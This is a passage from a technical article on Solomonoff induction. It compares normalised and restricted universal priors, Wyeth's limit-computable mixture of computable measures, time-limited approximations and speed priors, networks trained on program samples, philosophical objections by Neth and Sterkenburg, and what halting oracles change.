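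M_norm is limit computable, because a program can approximate it by normalising the stage estimates. But M_norm is a measure, and rising estimates of a measure come with an error bound. If a program could produce such estimates for M_norm, the bound would make M_norm computable, which the diagonal argument rules out. After normalisation, therefore, neither the prior nor the predictions can be approximated by rising estimates.

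The lost weight comes from programs that write only finitely many bits, so another repair is to remove those programs. Let N(x) be the probability that the universal machine writes an infinite sequence that begins with x. On the toy machine, this removes the programs 1110 and 1111 and leaves 5/8 for the string 0 and 1/4 for the string 1. The remaining programs never stop writing, so N(x0) and N(x1) add up to N(x) for every string x, and dividing every value by the total, here 7/8, makes N a measure.

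The two repairs give different predictions. After a first 0, normalisation gives another 0 a probability of 7/11, because the stopping program 1111 still counts towards 00. Removing that program instead gives a probability of 3/5.

N is much harder to approximate. Leike and Hutter write it as a limit,

N(x) = lim Σ M(xy), over all strings y of length n, as n → ∞.

The sum falls as n grows, because more and more programs have stopped writing. A computer can only approach each sum from below, so it has to follow a falling sequence using estimates that are still rising. A computer with a halting oracle could calculate each sum to any precision and so obtain falling estimates of N(x). Without the oracle, a computer may have no converging estimates. On Leike and Hutter's universal machine from the previous section, a program could use converging estimates to decide in the limit which programs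 halt on every input, which no program can do.

Rescaling N makes matters slightly worse, because nobody can calculate the total to divide by. On the same machine, the rescaled N has neither rising nor falling estimates, even for a computer with a halting oracle. Because the rescaled N is a measure, estimates from one side would supply estimates from the other, and the computer with the oracle could then compute it. That would make it limit computable for an ordinary computer, but it is not limit computable.

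Leike and Hutter place all these functions in the arithmetical hierarchy, a scale that ranks problems by how many layers of halting oracle they require. Four of its levels matter here:

- Σ⁰₁: an ordinary computer has rising estimates.
- Δ⁰₂: an ordinary computer has estimates that converge, perhaps with rises and falls.
- Π⁰₂: a computer with a halting oracle has falling estimates.
- Δ⁰₃: a computer with a halting oracle has estimates that converge, perhaps with rises and falls.

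| Prior | Values of the prior | Its predictions |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ⁰₁, not computable | Δ⁰₂, neither rising nor falling estimates |
| M, normalised | Δ⁰₂, neither rising nor falling estimates | Δ⁰₂, neither rising nor falling estimates |
| N (infinite outputs only) | Π⁰₂, not limit computable | Δ⁰₃, neither rising nor falling estimates even with the oracle |
| N, rescaled | Δ⁰₃, neither rising nor falling estimates even with the oracle | the same as for N |

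The negative results for N hold for specially built universal machines, and Leike and Hutter leave open whether they hold for others. They argue that an ideal predictor should at least be limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary computer can approximate it. Normalisation produces a limit computable predictor, but removing finite outputs can produce one that is not.

The predictions column also shows that M's rising estimates help a forecaster little. Although M and M_norm differ in the first column, they are on the same level in the second.

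### Mixing only the computable measures

A third way to avoid lost weight is to include only computable measures in the mixture. Each computable measure loses no weight, so a weighted sum of all of them, with weights that add up to 1, loses none either. But no program can list exactly the computable measures (see the section on mixtures), and this seems to rule out even a limit-computable mixture of this kind.

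Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, published a way round the obstacle in a blog post on 12 August 2026. He developed the algorithm with Aram Ebtekar and Marcus Hutter. It converts every program into a computable measure and preserves the measure of any program that already computes one, but the conversion itself is only limit computable.

We treat a program's outputs as answers to questions of the form "what is the value of x, to within 1/n?". Each answer is an interval of length 1/n that should contain the value. We put all such questions, for every x and n, into one fixed order. Stage t of the conversion works as follows.

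```
for each question, in order
    run the program on the question for at most t steps
    if it has not answered, stop asking
    if no measure can satisfy this answer and all the earlier ones, stop asking
    otherwise keep the answer as a constraint
choose a measure that satisfies all the constraints kept
```

Every step is a finite calculation. Checking whether some measure satisfies finitely many such constraints means checking whether a finite system of linear inequalities has a solution. The last line needs a fixed rule, and Wyeth's goes through strings in dictionary order, giving each as much weight as possible. With no constraints, all the weight goes to the sequence 000…. If the only constraint is that the string 1 has a value between 1/4 and 1/2, then 000… gets 3/4 and 1000… gets 1/4.

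As t grows, a program that computes a measure eventually returns an answer to every question, so the constraints narrow around each value and the chosen measures converge to the right one. Any other program fails at some question, either because it never returns an answer or because its answer contradicts earlier ones. The conversion never gets past that question, so there are only finitely many constraints and the chosen measure eventually stops changing. A fixed rule determines this final measure from those constraints, so it is computable as well.

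Let μ_i be the measure that the i-th program ends up with. The mixture

½·μ_1(x) + ¼·μ_2(x) + ⅛·μ_3(x) + …

contains every computable measure and nothing else. It is limit computable, because finitely many terms supply almost all of the sum and each of them converges. This does not conflict with the earlier impossibility proof. That proof needed a list from which a program could calculate each measure with a known error, and here no program can tell whether a given μ_i has reached its final form.

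The conversion has to ask the questions in a fixed order, because plain dovetailing would let a measure that is not computable into the mixture. Dovetailing would ask the program all the questions in parallel and keep each answer as it arrived. Consider a program that gives the empty string the value 1, gives the string of k ones and a zero the value 4^(−k) if the k-th program halts, and otherwise never answers. Under dovetailing, infinitely many answers arrive and infinitely many never do. The dictionary rule moves as much weight as it can to 000…, so in the limit the string of k ones and a zero has the value 4^(−k) if the k-th program halts and 0 if it doesn't. Computing this measure would solve the halting problem, so the measure is not computable. With the fixed order, the conversion stops for good at the first question that the program never answers.

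Wyeth presents the result as an answer to a conjecture that no such mixture is limit computable. The conjecture goes back to *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* (2004), where Hutter and Muchnik state it as fact, but only about one particular mixture, D. To construct D, they take Levin's list of lower semicomputable semimeasures, keep only the measures, and give each one the weight i^(−6)·2^(−i), where i is its position on the original list. They describe D as "not even approximable".

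The statement is correct for those weights. D gives the empty string the total weight of the entries that are measures. Each weight is larger than all the later weights together, so this total determines exactly which entries are measures. Deciding which entries are measures is as hard as deciding which programs halt on every input, and no program can do that even in the limit. Wyeth's mixture avoids the problem because it never discards an entry. If a program fails to compute a measure, its weight goes to some other computable measure. The later paper *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) calls the rescaled D "incomputable", which is also true of Wyeth's mixture and does not rule out limit computability.

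### How much the rising estimates are worth

Wyeth argues that M's rising estimates may not be a significant advantage over the new mixture. Learning and forecasting use conditional probabilities, and for both priors these are only limit computable. Both priors dominate all computable measures, but only the mixture is a proper probability distribution. If Wyeth is right, M has less claim to be the one natural universal prior.

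Sterkenburg reaches a similar position from the philosophical side. The move to semimeasures was meant to yield a universal predictor that belongs to the class it is universal for, but this fails when we consider predictions instead of priors. Only reliability on computable sources remains, and a mixture of computable measures provides that too. The mixture also assumes that some computable measure generates the data, which is easier to interpret than the assumption that a lower semicomputable semimeasure does.

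Hutter and Muchnik give another argument for the mixture. M's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, but this allows exceptions, and for some universal M these include sequences that are random in the sense of Martin-Löf, meaning that they pass every computable test of randomness. Hutter and Muchnik construct such an M and a random sequence of coin flips on which M gives the next bit a probability of at least 2/3 at a non-vanishing fraction of positions, when the correct value is 1/2. The predictions of D converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence. Wyeth expects the proof to carry over to the new mixture with suitable weights, but leaves the details as an exercise.

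The mixture does not dominate M, however, and on some infinite sequences M has the lower log loss. M's estimates also never fall, so each one gives a guaranteed upper bound on M's loss. If M_t(x) exceeds 2^(−50) at some stage, then M's total log loss on x is below 50 bits, and no later computation can change this. An estimate from the mixture may later fall, so it does not by itself guarantee such a bound.

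The staged conversion is slow as well. In any order of questions, at least half of all 100-bit strings come after 2^99 or more other strings. A program's answer about such a string has no effect until the program has answered for all the strings before it. The tally for M, however, needs only the bits that a program writes, so a short, fast program contributes early.

Wyeth is right about forecasts in the limit, since neither prior's predictions are easier to approximate in principle. The rising estimates are still useful to someone who has finite computing time or wants a guaranteed bound on past losses.

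### Limit-computable rivals

If M's predictions are only limit computable, it seems fair to compare them with all other limit-computable predictions, and some of these are better on particular sequences. Ebtekar and colleagues use the adversarial sequence from the diagonal argument, in which M assigns each next bit a probability of at most 1/2. Another limit-computable predictor can approximate M's predictions, compute the sequence from them, and predict each bit with certainty. After 1,000 bits, M's log loss is at least 1,000, while the other predictor's is zero.

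There is no best limit-computable predictor to replace M. A rival with access to any candidate's predictions can do to it what the first rival did to M. Sterkenburg adds that the two proofs, the diagonal argument and the inserted 0s, still work for machines with oracles, so no higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy has a best predictor either.

Beating M by a large margin takes an extraordinary amount of time, however. Let p be the rival's program, and let ν_t be the semimeasure we get by running p for t steps and using its current estimates. A machine can produce ν_t from two pieces of text, the program p and a description r of the number t. Since ν_t is computable, M dominates it, and the usual bound on regret becomes

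log loss of M − log loss of ν_t ≤ |r| + |p| + c,

where c depends only on the universal machine. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a sharper version with the mutual information between p and the data x in place of |p|. This is the logarithm of the factor by which M(x) would increase if the universal machine could consult p while running. A rival with a million lines of irrelevant code gains nothing from them under this version.

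The term |r| is the only one that grows with the running time, and it grows very slowly, because enormous numbers can have short descriptions. The record six-state machine from the previous section can be described in about 58 bits, and a program can use that machine's halting time as its time limit. If a rival's predictions on the data settle before the machine halts, running the rival for longer makes no difference, so we can take the halting time as t. Although t is far too large to write out, it allows the rival to gain only about 58 bits on M, apart from the contributions of p and c.

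A time limit equal to the longest run of any halting k-bit program can be described in only about k bits. The rival that predicts the adversarial sequence has a lead of at least 1,000 after 1,000 bits, so the bound requires |r| to be at least 1,000 − |p| − c for any time by which the rival's predictions have settled. The rival must therefore run for longer than every halting program shorter than 1,000 − |p| − c bits. As the sequence gets longer, this running time grows faster than any computable function.

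By comparison, an approximation to M that divides its time among programs can keep up with a short, fast predictor with a slowdown that is only exponential in the predictor's length. Ebtekar and colleagues also explain why the rival needs its enormous running time. A number that exceeds the running time of every halting program of k bits carries information, because a computer can use it to determine which of those programs halt. The rival's lead over M consists of information of this kind, which it can get only by running for long enough.

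## Stopping early: approximations with a time limit

M's guarantees hold for the tally's limit, but a forecaster has to stop the tally at some point and predict from the current estimates. For these estimates, the guarantees still hold relative to short, fast programs, but not relative to slow ones.

### What a stopped run guarantees

Suppose the computer divides its time by program length, as in schedules (c) and (d), and stops after T steps. If a program of l bits completes the string x after s steps of its own, the tally for x includes it once T reaches about 2^l · s. From then on, the log loss on x is at most l bits, just as under M. For a fixed T, each additional bit of program length halves the allowed running time. For example, a budget of 2^40 steps, about a trillion, covers all 20-bit programs that need up to a million steps and all 30-bit programs that need up to a thousand.

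This is much less useful for random data, because a program's length includes any random bits it reads. In T steps the computer writes at most T bits, so at most T strings of any given length have an estimate above zero. With a budget of 2^40 steps, that is fewer than one in 10^18 of all 100-bit strings. The stopped tally's log loss on 100 coin flips is therefore almost certainly infinite, while a predictor that gives each flip probability 1/2 has a log loss of 100 bits.

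Mixing predictors instead of printed strings fixes this. Each program now reads the data so far and calculates a probability for the next bit, and an l-bit program again gets 2^(−l) of the time. The forecast is an average of the probabilities calculated before the deadline, with each program weighted by 2^(−l) times the probability it gave to the earlier data. If no program is a prefix of another, this is a Bayesian mixture with a deadline, and its regret against an l-bit program that always answers in time is at most l bits. The predictor that always gives 1/2 is now one of the shortest programs.

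The slowdown is still exponential in the rival program's length. To match a 1,000-bit rival, the computer needs 2^1000 times as many steps.

### What a stopped run cannot learn

If a program determines when to stop, the stopped run is a computable predictor, and the diagonal argument gives a computable sequence on which this predictor never assigns the next bit a probability above 1/2. The program that prints the sequence may be quite short, perhaps 300 bits, because it needs only the forecasting procedure, the stopping rule and an instruction to choose the less likely bit. But this program is too slow to affect the stopped run's forecasts, because it has to repeat the forecaster's entire calculation to find each bit and its share of the computing time is far too small for that.

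Ebtekar and colleagues point out that if the missing program is added to the mixture by hand, the enlarged mixture has its own adversary, which needs about as much time as the mixture. Adding many such programs makes the forecaster much slower, and its regret can still be infinite.

Sterkenburg sees a dilemma here, because in every round the forecaster must decide when to stop and use the current estimate. If a computable rule determines when, the predictor is no longer universal. Otherwise, using the approximation requires something no computer can do, and it is misleading to call M attainable because we can approximate it.

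### The speed prior

A deadline is a crude device, since a program that is one step too slow counts for nothing. Schmidhuber proposed a prior that discounts slow programs gradually. Its defining postulate concerns FAST, the phase-by-phase version of schedule (c): the total prior probability of all strings that FAST cannot compute within time t should be inversely proportional to t. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so each gets half the weight:

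S(x) = ½·S_1(x) + ¼·S_2(x) + ⅛·S_3(x) + …,

where S_i(x) is the total weight 2^(−|p|) of the programs p that write x in phase i.

Schmidhuber had cosmology in mind. If whoever or whatever calculates our universe has limited resources, histories that take a lot of computation should be improbable. Truly random events take a lot of computation, so he predicts that beta decay will turn out to follow a short, fast pseudorandom generator.

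For the first sixteen years or so nobody had proved how well such a prior predicts. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, supplied the first bounds. They began by rewriting S as a sum over programs. A program that needs t steps to write x first does so in a phase numbered about |p| + log t. That phase and all later ones together give it a weight of about 2^(−2|p|)/t, up to a constant factor. S therefore penalises length twice, once through the program's weight and once through the phase. Filan and colleagues proposed a variant that penalises it once:

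S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)/t(p, x), over the minimal programs p for x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to write x. The variant satisfies the same kind of postulate. Every program for a string that takes more than t steps has a divisor above t, and by Kraft's inequality the weights themselves add up to at most 1, so all such strings together get at most 1/t.

On the toy machine with the slow program 1111, M(0) is 11/16. The slow program contributes 1/16, or 9% of that. Under S_Kt, 00 and 10 contribute 1/12 each, 110 contributes 1/32, and 1111 contributes 1/1,616, or 0.3% of the total.

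For the speed prior, unlike M, the error from stopping early has a known bound. After k phases, the later phases together can add at most 2^(−k). A string of n bits has a speed prior of at least roughly 2^(−2n), so slightly more than 2n phases are enough for any fixed relative accuracy. For S_Kt, the phases after the first k may add as much as 2/(k + 1), because many long programs might each finish as soon as they have read their input. The computer may then need around 2^n phases, each twice as long as the one before.

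| | Speed prior S | Variant S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a program of l bits that takes t steps | about 2^(−2l)/t | 2^(−l)/t |
| Time to calculate the value of an n-bit string | exponential in n | doubly exponential in n |
| The same, along a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |
| Wrong guesses in the first n bits of such a sequence | order of log n | order of log n |
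| Extra wrong guesses on random data from a polynomial-time source | no useful bound known | order of √(n log n) |

The last row shows the drawback of penalising length twice. A program that reproduces n coin flips has to read about n random bits, so S gives the flips a probability near 2^(−2n) instead of the correct 2^(−n). From this, Filan and colleagues could derive only a bound that grows in proportion to n, which is uninformative. They suspect that S does fail on random data, but the question was open when they wrote.

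Neither prior is computable in polynomial time, even approximately. If one were, the diagonal argument would yield a polynomial-time sequence that the prior predicts wrongly at every step, contradicting the bound of about log n errors. A method Vladimir Vovk published in 1989 runs in polynomial time, but its user must choose the time limit for the sources beforehand, and it may fail on any source that needs longer. S_Kt covers every polynomial limit at once, so computing it takes longer than any of them.

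### Running every small machine

Another kind of approximation limits the size of the machines. The coding theorem method runs every Turing machine with n states and two symbols, and D(n) assigns each string the fraction of the halting machines that output it. The method uses D(n) to estimate m, a counterpart of M for finished outputs. The value of m for a string is the probability that a universal prefix machine, fed coin flips, halts with exactly that string as its output. The method is named after Levin's theorem that the length of the shortest program that outputs a string and halts equals −log m, up to a constant.

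A machine's table has 2n entries. Each entry either writes a bit and halts, which gives two possibilities, or writes a bit, moves left or right and enters one of the n states, which gives 4n. So there are (4n + 2)^(2n) machines, the count given in *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (2026). The busy beaver machines described earlier have a few more possibilities per entry because they also move when they halt. The busy beaver number S(n) is a safe step limit.

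| States | Machines | Safe step limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 1 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 6 |
| 3 | 7,529,536 | 21 |
| 4 | 11,019,960,576 | 107 |
| 5 | 26,559,922,791,424 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | about 9.5 × 10^16 | unknown |

*Algorithmic Complexity for Short Binary Strings Applied to Psychology* (2011) describes the distribution D(n) for machines with up to four states, where known time limits determine whether each machine halts. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes that no program can compute D(n) for all n, so the method depends on such limits. Running all five-state machines to the safe limit could take about 10^21 steps. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* reports that researchers have nevertheless built tables by full or reduced enumeration of small machines, most notably those with five states.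 Six-state machines require sampling or a partial list.

For machines with more symbols, *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) bases the time limit on observed halting times. The researchers ran a large sample of machines and chose a limit by which nearly all the halting ones had stopped. In one sample, 325 billion halting machines produced 17.8 million different string patterns, an average of about 18,000 machines per pattern.

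These tables are useful for comparing short strings, but they have few of M's advantages. When a slow machine halts, the share of every string other than its output goes down, so the estimates no longer only rise. A string that a single five-state machine produces has a share of at least one in 2.7 × 10^13, so the method cannot report a complexity above about 45 bits. All machines with n states count equally, and no emulator argument links D(n) to predictors outside the list, so there is no bound on regret.

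### Sampling is easier than calculating

One can also feed coin flips to the universal machine, run it for t steps and keep its output. If stage t runs every branch for t steps, the output begins with x with probability exactly M_t(x). A single sample takes t steps, whereas calculating M_t(x) by following all the branches can take 2^t. Estimating M_t(x) by counting samples is faster only when the probability is large, because a string with probability 2^(−50) appears about once in 10^15 runs.

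There is probably no general shortcut. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) constructs a distribution that a computer can sample efficiently and that dominates, in a suitable sense, every distribution that programs can sample within a given polynomial time. But if one-way functions exist, no efficient program can calculate this distribution's probabilities or sample the continuation of a given string. Such functions are easy to calculate but hard to invert. Cryptography relies on them, though nobody has proved that they exist.

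A program can pick a random u and write f(u) followed by u. Sampling from this program is easy, but predicting what comes after f(u) requires finding an input that f maps to that value. The universal sampler runs this program with some fixed probability, so anyone who could correctly sample the universal sampler's continuations would invert f a fixed fraction of the time. Calculating the sampler's probabilities would also be enough, since the ratio of two of them gives the probability of a continuation.

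Samples alone are still useful for learning to label data. In the main setting of Voitovych and colleagues, a learner sees data points one after another and guesses a yes-or-no label for each. An unknown polynomial-time process generates the points, and a fixed rule from a known, sufficiently simple class determines the labels. Using samples from the universal distribution and a subroutine that finds a rule to fit any set of labels, the learner can reduce its error rate to zero in the long run, even though it cannot predict the points themselves. If the labels need not follow any rule in the class, samples of whole sequences are no longer enough, and the learner needs samples of continuations.

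*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys the same obstacle in terms of compression. Meta-complexity is the study of how hard it is to determine the complexity of an object. A typical problem is to decide whether any program of at most s bits produces the string x within t steps. Efficient estimates of this time-limited complexity would lead to an efficient, time-limited form of Solomonoff prediction, but they would also break cryptography. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short key into a long string that looks random. The key and the generator together are a short, fast program for that string, so good estimates would distinguish it from a truly random one.

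### Networks trained on the samples

A neural network can learn to predict from samples of programs' output, so nobody has to add up the programs' weights. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) ran random programs on universal machines, limiting the programs' length and running time, and trained networks to predict each next symbol of the output. After training, a network's parameters stay fixed, and it adapts to a new sequence only through the symbols it has read. They concluded that networks can learn universal prediction strategies this way. In later work that Ebtekar and colleagues cite, the generator of random programs evolves together with the network.

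The training works because a predictor's average log loss on samples from a distribution is lowest when its predictions match that distribution. Real networks don't quite reach this minimum, and they can't if some one-way function is hard to invert for fast networks as well as for other fast programs. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much harm a small excess above the minimum can do.

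In their definitions, a source is a measure that some monotone machine generates from random bits, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the source μ. The universal predictor ξ is a mixture of all sources, in which μ has a weight w proportional to 2^(−K(μ)). The divergence of another predictor ρ from ξ is the expected extra log loss of ρ, in bits, on data drawn from ξ itself:

D(ξ‖ρ) = the limit, as n grows, of the expected value of log( ξ(x) / ρ(x) ) for strings x of length n.

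Li and Teng measure the error on a source μ by taking the difference between ρ's and μ's probability for each possible next bit, squaring it, and adding up the expected squares over the whole sequence. If the divergence is at most η, then

total error of ρ on μ ≤ 1.1 · ( log(1/w) + η/w ), approximately.

The first term is the usual bound for ξ, of order K(μ). The second is of order η · 2^K(μ). A better analysis cannot remove it, because for every η > 0 there are infinitely many sources μ on which some predictor within divergence η of ξ has a total error of order K(μ) + η · 2^K(μ).

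The proof changes ξ's predictions only after a prefix that is improbable under ξ. Let z be a computable sequence and y a prefix of it to which ξ gives a small probability q. The new predictor copies ξ except for the N predictions that follow y along z, which are replaced with 1/2. Data drawn from ξ begin with y with probability q, and each replaced prediction then adds at most one bit to the divergence, so the divergence is at most q·N. On z itself, the predictor makes all N bad predictions, and each adds 1/2 to the error. With η = 0.001 and q = 2^(−30), N can be about 1.07 million, which makes the error about 537,000. By comparison, if z has a weight of about 2^(−30) in the mixture, the total error of ξ on z is at most about 21.

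Li and Teng prove that the extra error, averaged over sources according to their weights, is at most 0.69·η. In the example, 537,000 times 2^(−30) is 0.0005, or half of η. A network may therefore do very well on a benchmark that averages over many tasks and very badly on a rare one. The worst case, however, involves a predictor within η that is built to fail on one source, and networks need not fail in this way. If a particular family of tasks matters, drawing a fraction λ of the training data from it guards against the problem. The extra error on that family is then of order log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was before.

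On unlimited sequences, no computable predictor meets the condition that its divergence from ξ be finite. A predictor that met it would have a finite total error on every computable sequence, and by the diagonal argument no computable predictor does. For actual networks, the upper bound applies to sequences of a fixed length, or to mixtures of time-limited programs like those that Grau-Moya and colleagues used.

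### Two replies that do not fit together

Two well-known weaknesses of M are that it depends on the choice of universal machine and that it is incomputable. Defenders answer the first by noting that predictions from different machines almost surely converge as data accumulate, and the second by noting that M has computable approximations. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that defenders cannot give both answers at once, because computable approximations need not converge with each other.

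Every computable measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different measures can do this to different sequences. Suppose one forecaster uses the fair-coin measure, while another gives half the weight to the sequence 000… and half to the fair coin. If the data are all zeros, the second forecaster becomes ever more certain that the zeros will continue forever, while the first always gives this probability zero. The second forecaster initially gave the all-zeros sequence probability one half, and so gave the same probability to a permanent and growing disagreement with the first. Neth cites a general theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that if one measure gives positive probability to an event that another gives probability zero, it also gives positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

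If we admitted only approximations that rule out the same events, they would all rule out some of the same computable sequences, since each approximation rules out at least one. This is the kind of assumption about the world that M was meant to avoid. Neth also considers a defender who holds the exact prior M and uses approximations only to report it. He doubts that this is possible, since any physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior.

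Sterkenburg objects that "approximates M" hardly describes a method, because every computable method does so for a suitable universal machine and time limit. For any favoured method, one can build a machine that runs that method if its first input bit is 0. If the bit is 1, the machine idles for 10^100 steps and then behaves like an ordinary universal machine. This machine is universal, but within any feasible time limit only the favoured method contributes to its tally. The advice to approximate M is therefore no help in choosing a method. Sterkenburg thinks it more helpful to accept that every computable learner makes restrictive assumptions, and to think hard about which ones suit the problem.

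### What the replies achieve

Solomonoff's reply, which both Neth and Sterkenburg quote, was that algorithmic probability can serve as a "gold standard" for induction systems even though nobody can compute it. This answers the complaint that an incomputable prior is useless, because an ideal can guide people who never reach it, and Neth grants this for the sake of argument. It does not answer Neth's main point, because two methods can each pursue such a standard and still disagree forever. It also leaves open Sterkenburg's questions about which of the infinitely many standards to pursue and which approximations are better before the limit.

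The guarantee against short, fast predictors is a better answer to that last question. Once the machine is fixed, the guarantee covers more rivals as the budget grows, each with a known bound on regret. An arbitrary computable method has no such guarantee. This answer still depends on the choice of machine, however. The guarantee also holds on the idling machine, but almost no predictors are fast there, so it covers almost no rivals.

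A natural response is to compare only machines that can emulate each other with a short program and little slowdown. If the emulator is c bits long and takes at most k steps for each emulated step, a budget 2^c · k times larger covers all the rivals that the other machine covered, with at most c more bits of regret. This excludes the idling machine, whose delay makes k enormous, but many machines remain, and the factor 2^c can be large. Li and Teng find a similar dependence for trained predictors. If the complexity of every source differs by at most c bits between two machines, a predictor trained for one has an average extra error of order c + 4^c · η under the other, and 4^c is about a trillion when c = 20.

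The guarantee partly answers Neth's objection, because it secures agreement on some sequences. If two forecasters use machines that emulate each other efficiently, and both increase their time limits faster than any polynomial in the length of the data, both will learn every sequence that some program prints in polynomial time. They will therefore end up agreeing on those sequences, but they may disagree forever on slower ones. Neth would say that this replaces universality with the substantive assumption that the data are quick to compute. He would be right, though users of a speed prior make that assumption openly.

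## What a halting oracle or a data oracle changes

More computing time improves the estimates of M but never provides an error bound. A halting oracle would provide one. If only the forecaster has the oracle, the prior is still M, and the forecaster can compute it. If the programs can also call the oracle, some of them output sequences that no ordinary program can, so the resulting prior is larger, and the forecaster can't compute it even with the oracle.

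### Only the forecaster has the oracle

For any string x and any rational number b, the forecaster can write this program.

```
for t = 1, 2, 3, ...
    if M_t(x) is greater than b
        halt
```

A program that computes successive estimates of M(x) and stops once one exceeds b halts exactly if M(x) is greater than b, because the estimates converge to M(x) and never exceed it. The forecaster asks the oracle whether this program halts instead of running it. In Leike and Hutter's classification, statements of the form M(x) > b are Σ⁰₁, and a halting oracle can decide any Σ⁰₁ statement with one question.

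Since M(x) lies between 0 and 1, the forecaster can start with b = 1/2 and halve the interval with each answer. After k questions, the remaining interval has length 2^(−k). These are the first four questions for the string 0 on the toy machine with the slow program 1111.

| Does any estimate exceed … | Answer | M(0) is greater than | and at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2? | yes | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3/4? | no | 1/2 | 3/4 |
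| 5/8? | yes | 5/8 | 3/4 |
| 11/16? | no | 5/8 | 11/16 |

The third answer shows that 5/8, the estimate from stage 4 through stage 100, is too low. The forecaster learns this without running the machine for 101 steps.

The forecaster can also ask the oracle about single programs. For example, one program runs the toy machine on 1110 and halts as soon as the machine writes a bit. According to the oracle, this program never halts, so 1110 is a silent loop. The forecaster can subtract the weight of 1110 from the upper bound for M(0), which falls from 3/4 to the correct value, 11/16. The corresponding program for 1111 does halt, so the forecaster can run that branch until it writes a bit, without risk of waiting forever.

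On a universal machine, a halting oracle saves far more time. Without it, running programs until the estimate is within 2^(−k) of M(x) takes about as long as the longest run of any halting program of roughly k bits. With it, k questions give the same precision, since each answer halves the interval known to contain M(x).

Predictions need greater precision, because M(x) may be very small. It is at least 2^(−|x|−c), where c is the length of an emulator for the machine that copies its input. If x has 1,000 bits, 1,010 + c questions determine M(x) to within a thousandth of its value, and as many more determine M(x0) with the same absolute error. The ratio of the estimate of M(x0) to that of M(x) is then within 0.002 of the probability M gives to 0 as the next bit.

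With predictions accurate to within 0.1, the forecaster can also compute z, the adversarial sequence from the diagonal argument. M assigns the first n bits of z a probability of at most 0.6^n. This does not contradict dominance, because no ordinary program prints z.

### The programs have the oracle too

Let A be any oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question. We can write its answers as an infinite bit sequence on an extra read-only tape. M^A(x) is the probability that a universal monotone machine with this tape writes output beginning with x when fed coin flips.

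The only change to the dovetailing procedure is that the computer running the schedule must look up each bit of A that a program looks up. By any given stage, the programs have looked up only finitely many bits, and the machine still can't erase its output, so the tallies rise and converge to M^A(x). M^A is therefore lower semicomputable relative to A, and it also dominates every semimeasure with this property.

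Now let H be the halting oracle. M^H dominates M, because a machine can ignore the extra tape. M does not dominate M^H, because the ratio of M to M^H along the sequence z falls to zero. Some program of k bits prints z with the help of H, so M^H assigns every prefix of z a probability of at least 2^(−k), while M assigns the first n bits at most 0.6^n.

How much the oracle helps depends on the sequence. The i-th bit of the halting sequence is 1 if the i-th program halts and 0 if it doesn't. A program with H can copy this sequence from the tape, but M does almost as well. If an ordinary program contains n and the number of halting programs among the first n, it can run those n programs until that many have halted, and then print all n bits. For a million bits, the two numbers take fewer than 100 bits, so M's log loss is less than 100 bits plus the length of the instructions. By contrast, M's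 log loss on the first million bits of z is at least 736,000 bits.

### The regress

M^A is not computable from A for any oracle A, because the diagonal argument also works relative to A. If a machine could compute M^A using A, it could also print a sequence whose first n bits have probability at most 0.6^n under M^A, which the dominance of M^A rules out.

A stronger oracle does make M^A computable. Let A′ be the oracle that determines which programs with access to A halt. The forecaster can then halve intervals as before, using the estimates of M^A. But if the programs can also use A′, the prior becomes M^A′, which is not computable from A′.

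| The forecaster's oracle | Can compute | Cannot compute |
|---|---|---|
| none | each stage estimate M_t | M |
| H, for ordinary programs | M | M^H |
| H′, for programs that use H | M and M^H | M^H′ |

Combining all the levels doesn't help either. An oracle B that answers the halting questions of every level in this series is still a single oracle, so the argument applies to M^B.

Kusum (2026) says in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the obstruction persists for every deterministic oracle, which does not rule out avoiding it with an oracle that may answer at random.

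### The larger prior as a limit of ordinary ones

No ordinary computer can produce estimates that converge to M^H, because that would make M^H computable from H, which it is not. But M^H is still connected to ordinary priors through lower limits. The lower limit of a sequence is the largest L such that, for every ε > 0, the sequence eventually stays above L − ε. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … does not converge, but its lower limit is 0.

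Suppose that every program receives a whole number n for free on an extra tape, and let M[n] be the resulting universal prior. Bienvenu, Muchnik and colleagues (2012), in *Limit complexities revisited [once more]*, prove that

the lower limit of M[n](x), as n → ∞, equals M^H(x) up to a constant factor,

where the factor does not depend on x. Nikolay Vereshchagin had proved the corresponding theorem for the lengths of shortest descriptions in 2002, and *Limit complexities revisited* (2008) gave that theorem a simpler proof.

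A large number n can serve as a time limit. A machine given n can run the first n programs for n steps each and list those that halt. Unlike H, this list omits programs that halt later. But a program that writes x using H makes only finitely many queries to H before it finishes writing x. For all large enough n, the list agrees with H on those queries, so the program also writes x when it uses the list instead. This proves that the lower limit is at least a constant times M^H(x).

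The ordinary limit need not exist, because n can also contain information about x. For infinitely many n, the binary digits of n are a 1, then x, then some zeros, and a short program can copy x from n if it is also given the length of x. M[n](x) may be much larger than M^H(x) for these n, but such peaks do not raise the lower limit.

The other half of the theorem is that the lower limit is never much larger than M^H(x). The lower limit is a semimeasure, so if it were lower semicomputable relative to H, the result would follow from dominance. But confirming that it exceeds b would require finding an N such that, for every n ≥ N, some stage of the tally for M[n](x) exceeds a number slightly larger than b. That condition has two alternating quantifiers, "for every n" and "some stage", and H can only settle statements with one. Bienvenu and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the priors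 M[n] as they go.

```
for each string x, rational b and number N, in a fixed order
    consider raising the value of x to at least b in every M[n] with n ≥ N,
        and raising the prefixes of x wherever necessary
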